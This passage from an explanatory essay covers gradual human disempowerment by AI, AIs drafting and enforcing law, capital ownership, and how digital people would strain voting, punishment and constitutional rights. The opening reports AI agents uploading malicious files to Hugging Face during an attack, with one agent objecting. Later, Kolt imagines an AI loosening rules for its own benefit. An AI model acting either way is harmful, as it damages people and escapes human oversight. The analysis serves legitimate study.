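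At least one agent refused to take part. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face and judged this to be wrong, but the attack went ahead without it. Law-abiding AIs could protect people in such a case only if they outnumbered the others or could alert someone able to stop the attack.

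## The view that institutions would stand but stop serving people

People could lose most of their say over how they live even if no AI broke the law, no general staged a coup, courts kept sitting, elections took place on time and property deeds stayed valid. This could happen if governments and companies had listened to people mainly because they depended on human work. This loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation is called *gradual disempowerment*. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it could become permanent even if every AI did what its owner asked.

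### Why governments listen

People influence large institutions on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting. They also do so without trying, because a state or company that depends on human work has to keep its people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do more for people than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

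Governments have needed citizens to run the economy, pay taxes and fight. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers who turn up for work and don't change sides.

Suppose a government spends 10 units on schools and later collects 15 more in tax because the pupils earn higher wages. It has a reason to build schools even if it cares nothing for children. If AI does all the paid work, the same schools cost 10 units and bring in no extra tax, so children get schools only if someone in power wants them to have them.

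The best evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get more of their revenue from oil or other rents than from taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can ignore most of the population and buy the loyalty of the army and a small elite. Norway is an exception, because it has been rich in oil for decades and is still a democracy. This suggests that a country with strong institutions can come to depend less on taxpayers and still keep its elections, which is encouraging for the United States. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army. AI could remove that need too, which has never happened in an oil state.

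Suppose a town wants a data centre to stop using its water. In 1980, its residents could have voted for a candidate who agreed with them, and local employers would have supported her because they needed workers to stay. In 2080, the residents elect a similar candidate. She asks an AI to draft a bill, and it correctly reports that the bill would reduce tax revenue and send investment abroad. Her colleagues vote it down. The residents protest, but they can't strike because they have no jobs, and the police knew about the march a week earlier. Every step is constitutional. The Constitution's text and offices have survived, and it may even bind the company that owns the data centre, but voting no longer gets the town what it used to.

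### How each loss speeds the others

The process would probably start in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that US workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. An employer who can choose between a person and an equally good AI has many reasons to prefer the AI. It can work all night, anyone with enough computers can copy it, and the employer owes no minimum wage or payroll taxes for it. Students and firms may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, which would make people less competitive before the AI arrives.

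In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If the model is right, workers would have the least reason to complain in the years when a strike could still be effective.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, because nobody was left to spread it. AIs that write the news, make films and keep people company could go on spreading such an ideology no matter what it did to its human audience. People could lose control of human culture even if it survived. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence over the countries they live in.

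A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. If this wins it favorable laws and public support, it makes more money and can lobby harder. Tobacco companies tried to influence both governments and public opinion for decades, though they still needed human customers.

Remedies in one area can also weaken people in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could afford to eat. But citizens would then depend on the government for money, whereas the government used to depend on their taxes. They could no longer reduce its revenue by going on strike, and those who protested might lose their payments. Similarly, a government that regulated AI-made media to protect voters from manipulation would gain more control over what voters hear.

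Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that these losses could reinforce one another, but not that they must. The same connections let a healthy state restrain companies and let an angry public change the state. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine which effect would be stronger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the economic part as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford basic needs, but doesn't test whether each step causes the next. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma published a smaller-scale empirical study of disempowerment in people's real use of language models. It may show whether individuals hand their decisions to a chatbot, but not whether a state stops responding to people it no longer needs.

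Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking what fraction of major company decisions AIs make. If their account is right, these numbers should change well before elections stop working.

### When AIs write and enforce the law

Humans could lose control of law in the same way. Noam Kolt, who co-wrote the paper on legal alignment, expects AIs to become subjects of law, then users of it, and eventually its makers and enforcers. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) begins with a start-up whose founder hires AI agents instead of staff. One agent copies data from websites, another looks for ideas in patent databases, and a third writes optimistic forecasts for investors. Each could break a law that would apply to a human in its place, so in practice the agents are already subjects of law, even though no court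 can hold them liable.

AI agents use the law when they buy data, license a patent or sue a supplier who doesn't deliver. They can't yet do this in their own name, but they can hire a person to help. They would use the same statutes and courts as people do. The law might still change, because judges develop it through the cases that reach them. If AIs brought nearly all the cases, the rules on contracts and property would gradually come to fit disputes between AIs, even if every judge were human.

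AIs have also begun to help make law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI to draft national legislation, and some US federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. By any ordinary test, the water-meter law is as valid as the city's other laws, since elected councillors passed it and can repeal it.

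Kolt thinks that rules made by much more capable AIs could stop being law. People can follow a law only if it stays the same long enough for them to learn it, they can understand it, and it requires something they can do. It should also be public and apply generally. AIs could rewrite rules faster than anyone could read them, justify them in a language no human understands, or require precautions no human could take. Kolt argues that rules AIs kept adjusting in real time would amount to arbitrary power, which the rule of law is supposed to prevent.

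It is hard to say when institutions would stop serving people. Members of Congress already vote on bills they haven't read, and most people need a lawyer to understand their own tax affairs. AI could even improve matters by explaining the law to everyone for almost nothing. A reasonable threshold is the point at which no human expert can check whether the explanation is true. Before that point, people who dislike a rule can find out what it does and campaign against it. After it, they could still campaign, but they would have to rely on an AI's account of the rule. Congress could pass this threshold without any change to the Constitution, and its statutes would be as valid as before.

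The US Constitution relies on Congress, the president and the courts to check one another, which works best if they don't all make the same mistakes. Kolt warns that the AIs used in government may come from a handful of underlying models. If one model drafts a bill, advises the president on signing it and helps a judge decide whether it is constitutional, a single flaw could get past all three branches. An AI could also write rules for itself. Kolt imagines one that loosens the regulations on cryptocurrency so that it can trade, and he points out that several Claude models helped draft the constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude.

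AIs that enforce the law could make it harsher even if its text stayed the same. Human police miss most minor offences, and protesters against unjust laws have relied on this. If AIs caught and punished every breach, someone who broke a law to challenge it in court might face penalties before she could bring her challenge. If AIs could also choose which laws to enforce and against whom, they would have a power over ordinary people that is not set out in any statute.

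Kolt also worries about Salib and Goldstein's proposal to prevent a war by giving AIs contract and property rights. Companies have used their legal rights to shape the law in their own favour, sometimes against the public interest, and AIs could do the same. The proposal might therefore speed up a peaceful loss of control.

### Whether ownership would protect people

People who no longer work might keep their influence by owning capital, which includes factories, computers, software and anything else productive besides labour, as well as the money that buys them. Many writers expect capital to matter more than ever once AI can do all work. Talent is hard to buy today because the best researchers are rare and often care more about their project than their pay. With AI researchers, anyone who had enough computers could run as many copies as they liked.

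Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why this would change who gets rich. As long as production needs both tools and workers, returns on capital fall as it accumulates. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as the number of hammers grows, their owners earn less from each one and workers earn more. Owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income in developed countries. If robots can use the hammers, another hammer is always worth having, and the owners' share rises towards 100 per cent.

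Most people own very little of this capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent own no shares. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the country. Robot factories don't need houses, and Trammell and Patel consider housing almost uniquely unsuited to profiting from automation. The fastest-growing companies may also stay private and sell shares only to large investors. Trammell and Patel expect that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will end up with those who were richest at the start, saved the most and invested for the very long run.

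This is bad news for people without capital, but it assumes that human owners as a group would keep what they have. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a post on LessWrong, argues that they wouldn't, even in a peaceful world that respected all property rights. The Industrial Revolution made landowners relatively less important because most of the growth came from factories and railways that they didn't own. People who own an index fund of existing companies could end up in a similar position, since much of the growth would come from companies that don't exist yet. AIs able to own property would also keep a little of the value they created, because investors could never know exactly how much that was.

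If existing owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they will have half of the economy left after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. According to the post, 1 per cent is far too low, and more than half of new value probably goes to newcomers already. If the existing owners lost half of their share in each round, they would have less than 1 per cent of the economy after seven rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

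A holding can shrink as a share of all wealth in the same way, even if nothing is taken out of it. As an example with invented figures, suppose a pension fund owns 1 per cent of all wealth and total wealth grows by 30 per cent a year.

| What the fund does | Its growth per year | Its value after 30 years | Its share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds houses that keep their value | 0% | 1 times | 0.07% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
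| Holds today's big companies | 20% | 237 times | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.09% |
| Matches the market but pays out 5 points a year | 25% | 808 times | 0.68% | 0.46% | 0.31% |
| Matches the market and pays out nothing | 30% | 2,620 times | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Nobody takes anything from the fund in any of these cases. If it holds today's big companies, its members become 237 times richer, but their share of total wealth falls by nine tenths. They could buy far more of anything that AI makes cheap. But if the price of land rose in line with total wealth, they could buy only about an eleventh as much land as before. The same would apply to energy, or to political advertising if everyone else bid for it too. To keep their share, they would have to match the market's return and never spend the proceeds, which would make the fund of little use as a pension.

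Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between people who are rich but have little influence and people who can't afford necessities. The fund shows how people in the first group could end up in the second without any theft. If AIs bid up the price of farmland and energy faster than human incomes grew, people could go hungry while still legally owning all their property.

Ownership also gives less control than it seems to. Shareholders today know much less about a company than its managers do, and usually can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* predicts that this knowledge gap will widen when AIs run companies that no investor understands. People might lose practical control while still owning nearly everything.

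One commenter on the post replied that these problems would mostly disappear if people learned to make AIs that were both competitive and truly loyal. The commenter argued that aristocrats would probably still be in charge if they had owned 90 per cent of the capital when industry arrived, and if 90 per cent of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. This is a strong reply for people who own capital, but loyal AIs would do little for the 42 per cent of Americans without shares.

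### Votes without work

Like the pensioners in Dwarkesh Patel's comparison, landlords and people who live on dividends keep their rights without a job. But they all live in states that still depend on other humans to work, fight and pay taxes. A commenter on Patel's essay objected that it is hard to find a group that lost all its economic power and kept its political power. The commenter also thought Patel's example of Apple was weak, because the US government has so far always had human workers as its power base.

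Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They think redistribution could become easier after full automation, because governments would no longer need to let people keep their earnings as an incentive to work. Voters also tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than wages. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who aren't needed for production might still have power if they could do enough damage, since AI might let many people make dangerous weapons. But the ability to threaten a plague would protect people's rights less reliably than the ability to strike, because a government would have strong reason to use AI surveillance to remove the threat, and almost everyone would want it to.

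Redistribution would also have to work across borders. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one country raises its taxes. She leaves her existing capital where it is and puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. If it earns 100 per cent a year, this takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel also point out that the country which attracts the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, and then nobody could pressure it into raising its taxes.

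Voters could act before any of this happened. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. In their account, feedback loops only make things worse, but people who see a threat coming usually organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers at risk now are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, with the European Union perhaps better able than the United States to cushion job losses.

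Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they think AI could let the state predict unrest and stop it. That answer works only if the police are automated before most other jobs. If the other jobs go first, angry voters will face a government that still needs human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and they could win major concessions. Jedlička is probably right that people won't stay passive, though the machine-breakers of 1811 had little direct effect. Some workers would side with the AI industry because their jobs depended on it, and a country that slowed automation might lose investors to one that didn't.

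Laws passed early would be most useful if they kept governments dependent on people, for example by requiring human soldiers or human judges. An amendment that only promised every citizen an income would leave them relying on a government that no longer needed them. But rules requiring human staff would become more expensive each year as AI improved, so the pressure to repeal them would grow while people lost the means to defend them.

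People might also keep up by having AIs of their own. If every citizen had a loyal AI that could read new laws, check what officials told her and negotiate for her, legislation too complex for humans would be less of a threat. This would help only if poor people's AIs were nearly as good as those of large companies. Even if every AI serves its owner well, the result can be an economy that hardly any of the owners would have chosen, for example if each company's AI helps it replace its workers.

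Another commenter on the LessWrong post questioned whether a peaceful loss of control would be bad at all, since sophisticated AIs might deserve a share of the future just as children do. Someone jokingly replied by asking for all of the commenter's stuff. The reply is fair, because caring about AIs gives nobody a reason to expect that AIs will care back. But the loss would look different if some of the newcomers were digital people. The post expresses hope that humans will eventually upload themselves and merge with AIs so that they can compete again.

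If digital people could do useful work, governments would again have a reason to depend on people. This dependence would protect whoever did the work, so biological humans would benefit only if digital people had the same rights and voted to keep those rights.

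## Where digital people do not fit existing norms

Existing laws could fail even if AIs obeyed them, nobody staged a coup and governments still listened to voters. Those laws depend on facts about human beings that nobody had to write down. People have one body and a limited lifespan, take many years to grow up, can keep their thoughts private and have desires that no manufacturer chose. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky mostly assumes that digital people are like us, except that they live in virtual environments, run at different speeds and are easy to copy. Those differences are enough to disrupt rules on voting, punishment and much else.

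In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively describe changes that a society shared with digital minds might need. They want humans to welcome digital minds, so the problems they find don't come from hostility on either side. They suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. But beings of equal status don't always need the same treatment, they add, and copying in particular may call for different rules.

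### One person, one vote

Giving every adult an equal vote is a fair way to share power as long as nobody can manufacture adults. Suppose an emulated woman and all her copies each make one new copy every week. There are two of them after one week, four after two, and 2^28, or about 268 million, after 28. In a country with 200 million other voters, they would then be the majority. If the leading candidates in an election were 4 million votes apart, 22 weeks of copying would be enough to decide it.

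She would need a lot of computers, since the hardware would have to double each week along with her copies. But she might need most of the copies for only a day. If running one for a day cost $10, an invented figure, 4.2 million votes would cost $42 million, far less than presidential campaigns already spend. Karnofsky also imagines temporary copies that finish a task and then retire at a very slow speed that is cheap to run. A copy running at a thousandth of human speed would experience the four years between presidential elections as about a day and a half.

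The woman might have made the copies to do useful work rather than to rig an election, and each copy would have as much at stake in the result as anyone else. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Biological parents can't exploit the rule in this way, because a child takes 18 years to reach voting age and may then vote differently from its parents.

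The table compares four remedies, using the woman's 268 million copies and the 200 million other voters.

| Rule | Voting power of the copies | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 57% of all votes | Everyone else's influence |
| One vote per original | One vote between them | A separate vote for each copy |
| Limit on copying | One vote for each permitted copy | Freedom to reproduce |
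| Votes endowed by the parent | One vote, divided as parents choose | Equality between voters |
| Separate chambers | Control of the digital chamber | Majority rule |

Giving each original one vote, shared among its copies, would be fairest soon after copying, when the copies still agree about nearly everything. Twenty years later, one may be a nurse and another a designer of virtual worlds, and both would share a vote with millions of near-strangers. The rule also assumes that every mind has an original, but in Karnofsky's scenario on Cold Takes, two digital people can have a child whose mind is a hybrid of theirs. A company could also alter each copy slightly and claim that each is an original.

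A limit on copying would keep votes equal, but it would have to be strict. A population of one million digital voters growing by 10 per cent a year would reach 200 million after about 56 years, and at 2 per cent a year it would get there after about 268 years. Officials would also need a way to find illegal copies on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might get less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them. This would be a good deterrent, but the copies would have less power because of something their creator did.

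If a digital person had to give each new copy part of her own vote, she could not gain votes by copying herself. But if every voter split her vote equally with one new copy, each would have 1/1,024 of a vote after ten rounds. People whose ancestors had often copied themselves would have almost no say. The rule would also favour biological families unless it applied to them too. If it did, a couple with three children would have two votes between the five of them.

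Separate chambers, one elected by biological people and one by digital people, would stop either group from outvoting the other if every law needed the approval of both. The chambers might often disagree, and then no law would pass. Digital people would also still race to copy themselves for votes in their own chamber, so it would need one of the other remedies as well. An emulated human who had voted alongside her neighbours for fifty years would have to vote for a different chamber from them.

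The psychologist Lucius Caviola suggests that biological humans might govern the Earth and digital minds the rest of the accessible universe. Digital minds could still visit or work on Earth, but they couldn't vote there. Existing constitutions could then continue on Earth almost unchanged. Caviola calls the idea speculative and compares it to relations between the United States and Canada, where the United States could invade but doesn't. The arrangement would depend on similar restraint by digital minds, who would have nearly all the resources.

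A limit on copying would change existing law the least, because elections could continue as before. But it would require by far the most policing, and a country that adopted it might grow more slowly than one that didn't.

### Children who arrive in a week

Most democracies let adults have as many children as they like and promise to keep those children out of severe poverty. Governments can afford to do both because humans reproduce slowly. A government that paid 200 million citizens $1,000 a month would spend $200 billion a month. If a digital person and her copies also qualified, and their number doubled every week, the monthly bill would be about $468 billion after 28 weeks. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction even in the short run.

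In Karnofsky's scenario, digital people may copy themselves only if they pay to guarantee the copy a reasonably long life, and the copies owe their creators nothing. This rule would protect the government's budget, but rich people could make many more copies than poor people. It also wouldn't stop population growth if copies earned more than they cost to run, because each generation could pay for the next.

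Existing law relies on most parents to care about their children. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a company or government creating digital minds for its own purposes may not care about them. They therefore want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives. Creators of digital people might need a licence, even though biological parents don't need one to have a child.

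### Prison at a thousand times the speed

Karnofsky thinks digital people might run thousands or even millions of times faster than humans. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the experience of time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a ten-year prison sentence would feel like 10,000 years to a prisoner running a thousand times faster than a human, and like less than four days to one running at a thousandth of human speed.

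A court could count the years that the prisoner experiences instead. The fast prisoner would then finish a ten-year sentence in less than four days, perhaps while her victim was still in hospital. Prison normally punishes offenders and keeps them away from the public for the same length of time, but here she would experience ten years of punishment while the public was protected for only a few days. A judge could make the two periods equal again by requiring her to run at human speed. That seems sensible, but it would give the state power over how fast people think.

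Copying also makes it harder to decide whom to punish. If a thief copies herself after a theft, she and her copy both remember committing it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share responsibility, much as the law holds people responsible for what they did years earlier. They also warn that some groups of minds might willingly sacrifice their members for a common goal, so the threat of punishing individual members wouldn't deter the group. The law might have to threaten the group's goal or whoever created the group.

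Legal deadlines would pose similar problems. A litigant who thinks a thousand times faster than her human opponent would experience a 30-day limit for an appeal as about 82 years.

Fast minds could also make wars and revolutions more frequent, just as fast AI could make coups more frequent. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a biological human would have to survive all of them. If a country normally had one upheaval a century and events happened only ten times faster, someone who lived 80 years would go through eight.

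### When thoughts are files

Police with a warrant can search someone's house and read her diary, but they can't read her mind. A digital person's thoughts would be data on a computer, so the owner of the computer might be able to inspect or copy them. Lawmakers could respond by giving those data stronger legal protection than any house has.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that completely protecting freedom of thought could be dangerous, because a very capable digital mind might create other conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". Absolute freedom of thought is easy to defend when thoughts can't have victims. Digital people might also need something like child protective services, in case the owners of their servers mistreat them in secret.

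Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector that has full access to a computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then erases its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it works. This would be better than a human search in one respect, because a police officer can't choose to forget what he read in a diary.

However, if inspecting minds took little work, it would be tempting to search everyone. An inspector that checked 268 million minds and wrongly accused one in 10,000 would accuse about 26,800 innocent people. A government could also tell it to look for disloyalty instead of cruelty, and dissidents could no longer count on the police being too busy to search them.

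### Owners who don't die

As Karnofsky notes on Cold Takes, digital people need not age or die, so inheritance might never redistribute what they own. If every owner of a fortune leaves it to two children, the tenth generation has 1,024 owners. Someone who doesn't die never has to divide her fortune, and an estate tax would never apply to it. Lawmakers could fix some of these problems fairly easily, for example by taxing fortunes every thirty years and replacing jobs for life with fixed terms.

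Digital people would make it harder to decide who had died. Suppose a company scans a man's brain shortly before his death and uses the scan to make an emulation of him. His widow expects to inherit the house, but the emulation insists he is still alive and owns it. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation can count as survival, much as someone can survive a coma. If a court agreed, the widow would inherit nothing. But if the company had made two emulations, both would remember buying the house and have the same claim to it.

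Karnofsky's scenario avoids this dispute by making each copy a new person with its own rights and money. The rule is clear, but it would disappoint people who uploaded themselves to keep living. They would have to give their property to the emulation in advance, and creditors or relatives might object.

Digital people could die for lack of money. In Karnofsky's scenario, a server company may stop running someone when their prepaid contract ends. Ordinary eviction law would be a poor guide to such cases because it was written for tenants who may lose their homes, and a digital person who can't pay could lose her life.

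### Consent by design

The law relies on consent to distinguish a job from forced labour and surgery from assault. This works reasonably well because an employer can't decide from the start what his employees will want. A company that designs digital minds might be able to create workers who want exactly the work it offers.

Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is always wrong to design a mind's motives. They think an AI able to give informed consent shouldn't work without it, but that consent isn't always enough protection. Suppose one person in a million would happily work 100 hours a week for only her keep. Today she has almost no effect on other people's wages. If she could copy herself, her copies could fill every vacancy, and each would sincerely agree to the terms. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the result could be an "enormous exploited underclass".

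In *Imagining Yourself as a Digital Person*, Karnofsky considers whether temporary copies who help a permanent version of themselves would be treated unfairly. A copy might remember agreeing to the plan, which is better than having no say in it. But the person who agreed may have expected to wake up as the permanent version, so the copy might no longer like the plan.

One safeguard would be to keep an earlier version of a digital person and let it approve or veto changes to the later one. This could protect an employee whose company wanted to make her more loyal, but it wouldn't help a mind that was created loyal. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

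### Whether AI creates a constitutional moment

The philosopher Adam Bales argues that AI presents a "constitutional moment", a time when a society has to renegotiate its basic structures. He imagines that ten million alien refugees crash on Earth in 2025 and can't leave. They are enough like humans to live alongside them, but have different needs, values and abilities, so the two groups must work out new rules for a shared society. These rules include unwritten norms as well as laws, and Bales thinks working them out could take decades. He offers this as a helpful way to think about AI, not as a full defence of the claim.

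He gives three reasons why AI could create such a moment. First, the changes could be radical, because AI will affect work, health care, education and war, and because AIs may become independent agents or even conscious ones. Second, the changes could be rapid, because anyone with an internet connection can start using AI without waiting for an employer or a government, whereas companies had to build new factories to benefit from electricity. Third, power would become more concentrated once leaders no longer depended on people, as in gradual disempowerment.

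The aliens all arrive at once, which makes Bales's case look stronger, since people could decide how many digital people to create and how quickly. But the aliens also make the case look weaker. Refugees who had one body each and lived at human speed would fit fairly well into existing immigration law, which already lets newcomers work and own property before they can vote. Ten million of them would also be a small minority in a world of eight billion. Digital people would be harder to include because a small minority of them could become a majority within months.

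A defender of continuity could reply that a society can renegotiate its norms without abandoning them, because existing norms also govern how norms are changed. Bales accepts this, and thinks current structures will almost inevitably shape the process and that some parts of them will probably be treated as fixed. If a legislature decided that copies must wait 18 years before voting, it would change an important rule by an ordinary method. Legislatures already adapt rights. Bostrom and Shulman think free speech would need adjusting for AIs with superhuman abilities, and compare this to campaign finance laws that restrict what billionaires and companies can do.

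Companies are the best precedent for bringing digital people under existing law, since the law absorbed companies without a new constitution. But lawmakers could deny companies a vote without wronging them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the "fictional" personhood of companies from the kind suited to beings with fundamental rights. It finds a growing consensus that the reasons for considering AI personhood support the second kind. It also cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions, which found little support among judges for expanding fictional personhood. This suggests that digital people wouldn't be content with the status of a company, and that companies are a poor guide to their treatment.

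Bales gives a good reason to renegotiate the old norms rather than keep them, which is that an unchanged rule can have very different effects if circumstances change enough. For example, a country could leave its equal-vote rule unchanged and still hand control to whoever made the most copies.

The reply from continuity also depends on timing, because many procedures for changing the rules involve counting votes. If the woman's 268 million copies could already vote, they could decide whether to limit copying, and the procedure would no longer protect the people it was supposed to protect. A country would be safer if it settled the rule on copying before it admitted digital voters. But it would then be deciding without the people most affected, who might later call the rule illegitimate. A temporary limit with a fixed end date would be a reasonable compromise, and it would fit Bales's view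 that people should avoid permanent decisions until they have had time to reflect.

Few people are preparing such rules. *Digital Minds Governance*, which draws on interviews with 29 experts between February and April 2026, concludes that the subject "barely exists as a field". It also considers what society should do while it remains radically uncertain about AI consciousness. In a later paper, described in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, Bales and Iason Gabriel argue that public deliberation can produce broad agreement on how to treat AIs even if people still disagree about whether AIs are conscious.

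### Whether people would admit digital minds

Digital people could swamp an election only if they were allowed to vote. Caviola distinguishes *willing digital servants*, who are content to be property, from *self-determining digital minds*, who want freedom and rights. An accurate emulation of a human would belong to the second group. Companies might also create self-determining minds because customers want replicas of dead relatives or companions who seem authentic. Other minds might develop a desire for freedom by accident.

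Caviola thinks that people might give digital minds rights out of conscience, and that humans could lose control as a result. Before any legislature considers the question, a court might also rule that existing law protects a digital mind, and that ruling could be hard to reverse. If digital minds could vote and own property, they might come to outnumber humans and own more than humans do. Humans might keep powerful AI servants, but those servants probably wouldn't have votes to cast in their owners' interest.

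Letting digital minds vote could go badly for humans even if those minds shared human values. If the resources needed to support one biological human could support 1,000 equally happy digital people, a kind digital voter might conclude that it was wrong to use them on one human. Caviola also gives reasons for hope. Digital minds might feel grateful to the humans who created them, or keep old institutions out of respect for established norms, as some countries keep their monarchs. He calls the whole analysis highly uncertain.

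Most Americans currently oppose legal rights for AI. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,585 people in which 77 per cent of registered voters thought AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11 per cent thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and about 12 per cent weren't sure. Support for legal rights or personhood was the same among Republicans and Democrats, but higher among people aged 18 to 29, at 21 per cent. In an October poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

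Support is higher when a question specifies that the AI is sentient, meaning able to have experiences. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues analysed surveys of 3,500 Americans from 2021 and 2023 in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). In 2023, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on developing it. Someone can consistently support both, because they may oppose creating sentient AI but think it would deserve rights if it existed.

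The next wave of that survey, in late 2024, covered 1,099 adults. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 66 per cent supported a ban and 17 per cent believed sentient AI already existed. It is unclear whether support had risen or fallen since 2023, because they put that year's figure at 62 per cent instead of 69. In a second 2024 sample, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies, 57 per cent supported a ban, so the result also depends on who is surveyed.

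People who already rely on AI for emotional support may be more sympathetic to legal rights for AIs. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) reports that, of 353 such people surveyed, 38 per cent favoured limited rights for some very advanced AIs, 8 per cent favoured eventual rights similar to those of humans, and 34 per cent opposed any legal rights. The sample was small, and people who choose to confide in an AI may already differ from others, so the survey doesn't show that using AI changes anyone's mind.

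Experts expect the public to become more sympathetic once digital minds exist. Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. Caviola reports that they expect roughly half of citizens to support basic protection from harm, and about a third to support wider civil rights, within a decade of the creation of digital minds. These experts study digital minds and may overestimate how much other people will care. Even if they are right, digital people could be protected from cruelty but unable to vote for a long time.

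Emulated humans might gain support faster than other AIs. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* reports that in its 2021 wave, moral concern averaged 3.33 for exact digital copies of human brains and 2.46 for video game characters. The June 2026 poll asked about advanced AI systems in general, so some voters who rejected rights for them might answer differently about an emulation of a family member.

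## How the US Constitution would apply to digital people

No American court has had to decide whether an emulated human has constitutional rights. Suppose Ann, who was born in Ohio, dies, and a company there starts running an emulation of her. The Constitution gives some rights to every "person", some to "citizens" and some to "the people". It defines only citizens, and defines them as a kind of person, so judges would have to decide whether Ann's emulation is a person.

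Ann's emulation can claim to be Ann and argue that her rights survived the scan, just as they would have survived a heart transplant. An AI that was never human can only argue that the law should recognize a new kind of person. The emulation would also have to argue this if the biological Ann were still alive, because no judge would rule that the living woman was no longer Ann.

### Who has counted as a person

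The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and from taking private property for public use without fair payment. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, requires the states to provide due process too, and to give every person equal protection of the laws. If the emulation is a person, Ohio can't delete her without a fair hearing. But these clauses restrain only governments, so the company that owns the server could still delete her unless another law prohibited it.

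Judges who look for what the words meant in 1868 would find that a "person" was a human being or, in some legal settings, a company. Ann's emulation could reply that old words can cover new things, as freedom of the press covers websites. That reply is stronger for her than for a chatbot because she remembers being the kind of person the drafters had in mind.

Companies got constitutional rights through the courts. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Chief Justice told the lawyers that the Supreme Court didn't want to hear argument about whether equal protection covered corporations, since all the justices thought it did. Later courts protected corporate property and speech and gave companies some protection against searches, but refused them the privilege against self-incrimination. No company can vote in a federal election. Courts could therefore give an AI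 only some of a person's rights, and could do so without a constitutional amendment.

The history of slavery shows that the word "person" can give people very little legal protection. The original Constitution referred to enslaved people as persons three times. One clause counted three fifths of them when allotting House seats, and another required free states to return those who escaped. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that the descendants of slaves couldn't be citizens, even if they were free and born in the country. It took a civil war and three amendments to end this system.

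Attempts to free captive animals through US courts have so far failed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, has sought their release through habeas corpus, the procedure that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. In 2014, a lower New York court refused to free a chimpanzee because he couldn't bear legal duties. New York's highest court refused by five votes to two in 2022 to free Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, and Colorado's highest court refused to free five other elephants in 2025.

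A digital person could sign a contract, pay taxes and stand trial, so she would pass the test that the chimpanzee failed. But the judges in Happy's case also held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and they worried about what a ruling for the elephant would do to farming, pet ownership and medical research. A ruling that an AI is a person would also threaten every company that owns an AI. A judge could recognize Ann's emulation as a person with less fear of the consequences by limiting the ruling to minds that continue a human life.

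### The argument since 1992

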